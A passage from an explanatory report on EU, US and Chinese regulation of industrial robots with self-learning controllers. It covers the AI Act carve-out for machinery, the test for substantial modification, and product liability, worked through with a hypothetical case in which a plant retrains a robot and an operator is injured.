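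The European Union also limits how far a machine may change itself. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct the machine. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine learns. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazardous situation. A robot may therefore learn a better grasp while it works, but it may not learn to shorten its protective distance if that could let it hit someone.

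### The dispute over the AI Act

A learned person detector would also have come under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside check. The detector's developer would have had to manage the quality of training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents.

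The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempted machinery from these directly applicable duties. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

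Industry argues that one machine should not have to satisfy two laws with overlapping rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that deals with occupational risks at European level, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. In principle, its manufacturer no longer needs one assessment under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. The two laws also define a safety component differently, which could lead to disputes about which duties apply. But the AI Act already let companies combine much of this work, for example by adding AI risks to an existing risk management system, so the change saves less effort than removing a complete second procedure would.

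The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), writing in Social Europe, argues that the change leaves a gap in workers' legal protection. In its example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Standards may help in the meantime, but ETUC says they can't create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

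The gap exists mainly because the regulation that moved machinery out of the AI Act also postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in all regulated products until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Machinery would have had to wait until then even if it had stayed under the Act. Moving it out adds the risk of a late or weak replacement, since the duties would have started automatically on that date but now depend on the Commission finishing its work. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, notes that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

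From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess self-evolving safety components, and data on their safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. ETUC therefore also overstates its case when it writes that the Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. However, these records are kept only so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. ETUC is right that the Regulation gives the forklift driver or a safety representative no right to see them.

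ETUC also worries that lawmakers could narrow the definition of a safety component. The new definition covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which clearly includes an emergency brake. It also covers any component whose failure endangers people. A learned grasping controller is harder to classify. The European Union says that automation and performance optimisation alone are not safety functions, but a controller may still endanger people if its mistakes can make the robot drop a casting. This question would not arise if the gripper held the part even when the controller made a mistake.

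### The United States and China

The United States has no federal rule specifically for industrial robots, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce this general duty, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. OSHA's general rules on guarding machines and disconnecting their power during maintenance also apply.

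The national version of ISO 10218 can help prove two of these points, because it describes both the hazard and a remedy. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) notes that the United States adopted earlier editions as ANSI R15.06 and Canada as CSA Z434. A3, the American automation trade association, has since published an edition of R15.06 based on the 2025 text of ISO 10218. The standard remains voluntary, but an employer who ignores it will struggle to claim that nobody knew about the danger.

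This general duty binds the employer, not the robot's maker. An American plant can use a machine-learning system to detect people without having it assessed by a notified body or any equivalent, although customers and insurers may demand a certificate. The system of regulation adapts easily to new technology but gives employers less guidance in advance, and much of the enforcement comes only after an accident or a complaint.

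China also relies heavily on standards. Its industry ministry's draft plan for humanoid standards runs to 2028, so it shows the direction of future rules more than what a factory must do today.

### A retrained robot and an injured worker

Suppose a plant in the EU buys the lathe cell from an integrator in March 2027. A learned controller plans the grasps, and a laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes too close. A year later, the plant switches to a longer casting. Its engineers record new demonstrations and retrain the controller, which now carries the casting with one end sticking out 30 centimetres farther. Nobody enlarges the scanner's protective zone. The scanner works correctly, but it triggers the stop 30 centimetres too late, and the casting's rim cuts the operator's forearm.

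The plant had to reassess the risk before using the new controller, because EU law on worker protection requires employers to update their risk assessments when equipment or working conditions change, whoever made the machine. If the integrator intended the plant to retrain the controller, its own earlier assessment should have covered the foreseeable results, and its instructions should have set limits such as a maximum casting length.

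Whether the plant also became the manufacturer depends on whether the retraining was a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, a change has to meet all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine is on the market or in service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes certain further protection necessary. This means either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

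Retraining is a digital change, and here it increased the risk. The second condition, which concerns whether the change was foreseen, depends on the integrator's documents. If they allowed retraining for castings of this length, the change was foreseen and the plant did not become the manufacturer. If they allowed only shorter castings, the change was probably not foreseen.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, and it could lead to different legal results for two equally serious injuries. If enlarging the existing scanner's zone would have been enough, the plant did not need to add a protective device, so on a literal reading the modification was not substantial. But if the new path also brought the casting to face height, where an ankle-high scanner cannot detect a person leaning in, the cell may have needed a second sensor connected to the safety controller. The modification would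 then have been substantial even if the plant never installed the sensor, because the test is whether the change requires one.

The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described slow progress on guidance about substantial modification, which the chapters approved in November do not cover. Until this guidance appears, a plant should record why it considers a change substantial or not. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from the Dutch technology industry association FME, also stresses thorough documentation and risk assessment.

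A plant that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including the technical documentation, the declaration of conformity and the CE mark. It can do the conformity assessment itself for a controller that only plans grasps, but it needs a notified body if it retrains a self-evolving person detector.

### Who pays

An injured operator usually receives money first from her country's accident insurance or social security system, which pays regardless of fault. She may have a further claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by its defective products, even if the manufacturer was not negligent, and expressly counts software as a product. An insurer that has paid her may also be able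 to recover its costs from the manufacturer.

The Directive generally adopts the product safety law's definition of a substantial modification, so the uncertainty about the fourth condition affects liability too. The likely results are:

| What happened | Who is liable as manufacturer |
|---|---|
| The integrator supplied or approved the retraining | The integrator, even if the defect arose after delivery |
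| The plant made a substantial modification on its own | Probably the plant, for defects related to the modification |
| The plant made a smaller change on its own | The integrator, but only if the cell was already defective when delivered |
| The integrator built in a model that was itself defective | The integrator and the model's developer |

The Directive treats a company that modifies a product as its manufacturer if the company then sells the product or puts it into service. Courts may have to decide whether a plant that modifies its own robot and keeps using it meets this condition.

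The operator could also be worse off if her employer is the manufacturer. In Germany, for example, the law generally protects an employer from injury claims by its own insured workers unless the employer caused the accident deliberately. If that protection also covers product liability claims, she would receive the insurance benefits but no damages for pain and suffering, which she could have claimed from an outside integrator. Workers' compensation laws in the United States also generally prevent injured workers from suing their employers, so they often sue the machine's maker instead, as Robert Williams's family sued Litton.

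In a product liability claim, the operator normally has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. Proving a defect in a neural network would be very difficult without the manufacturer's records, so the Directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Courts can also relieve a claimant of part of the burden of proof if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to meet.

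The old and new versions of the controller, the training data and the test results would show what changed and whether anyone checked it. An integrator whose instructions clearly limit retraining can use these records to show that the plant's operator exceeded the limits. If the integrator supplied the retraining tool without limits, the same records could help the operator win.
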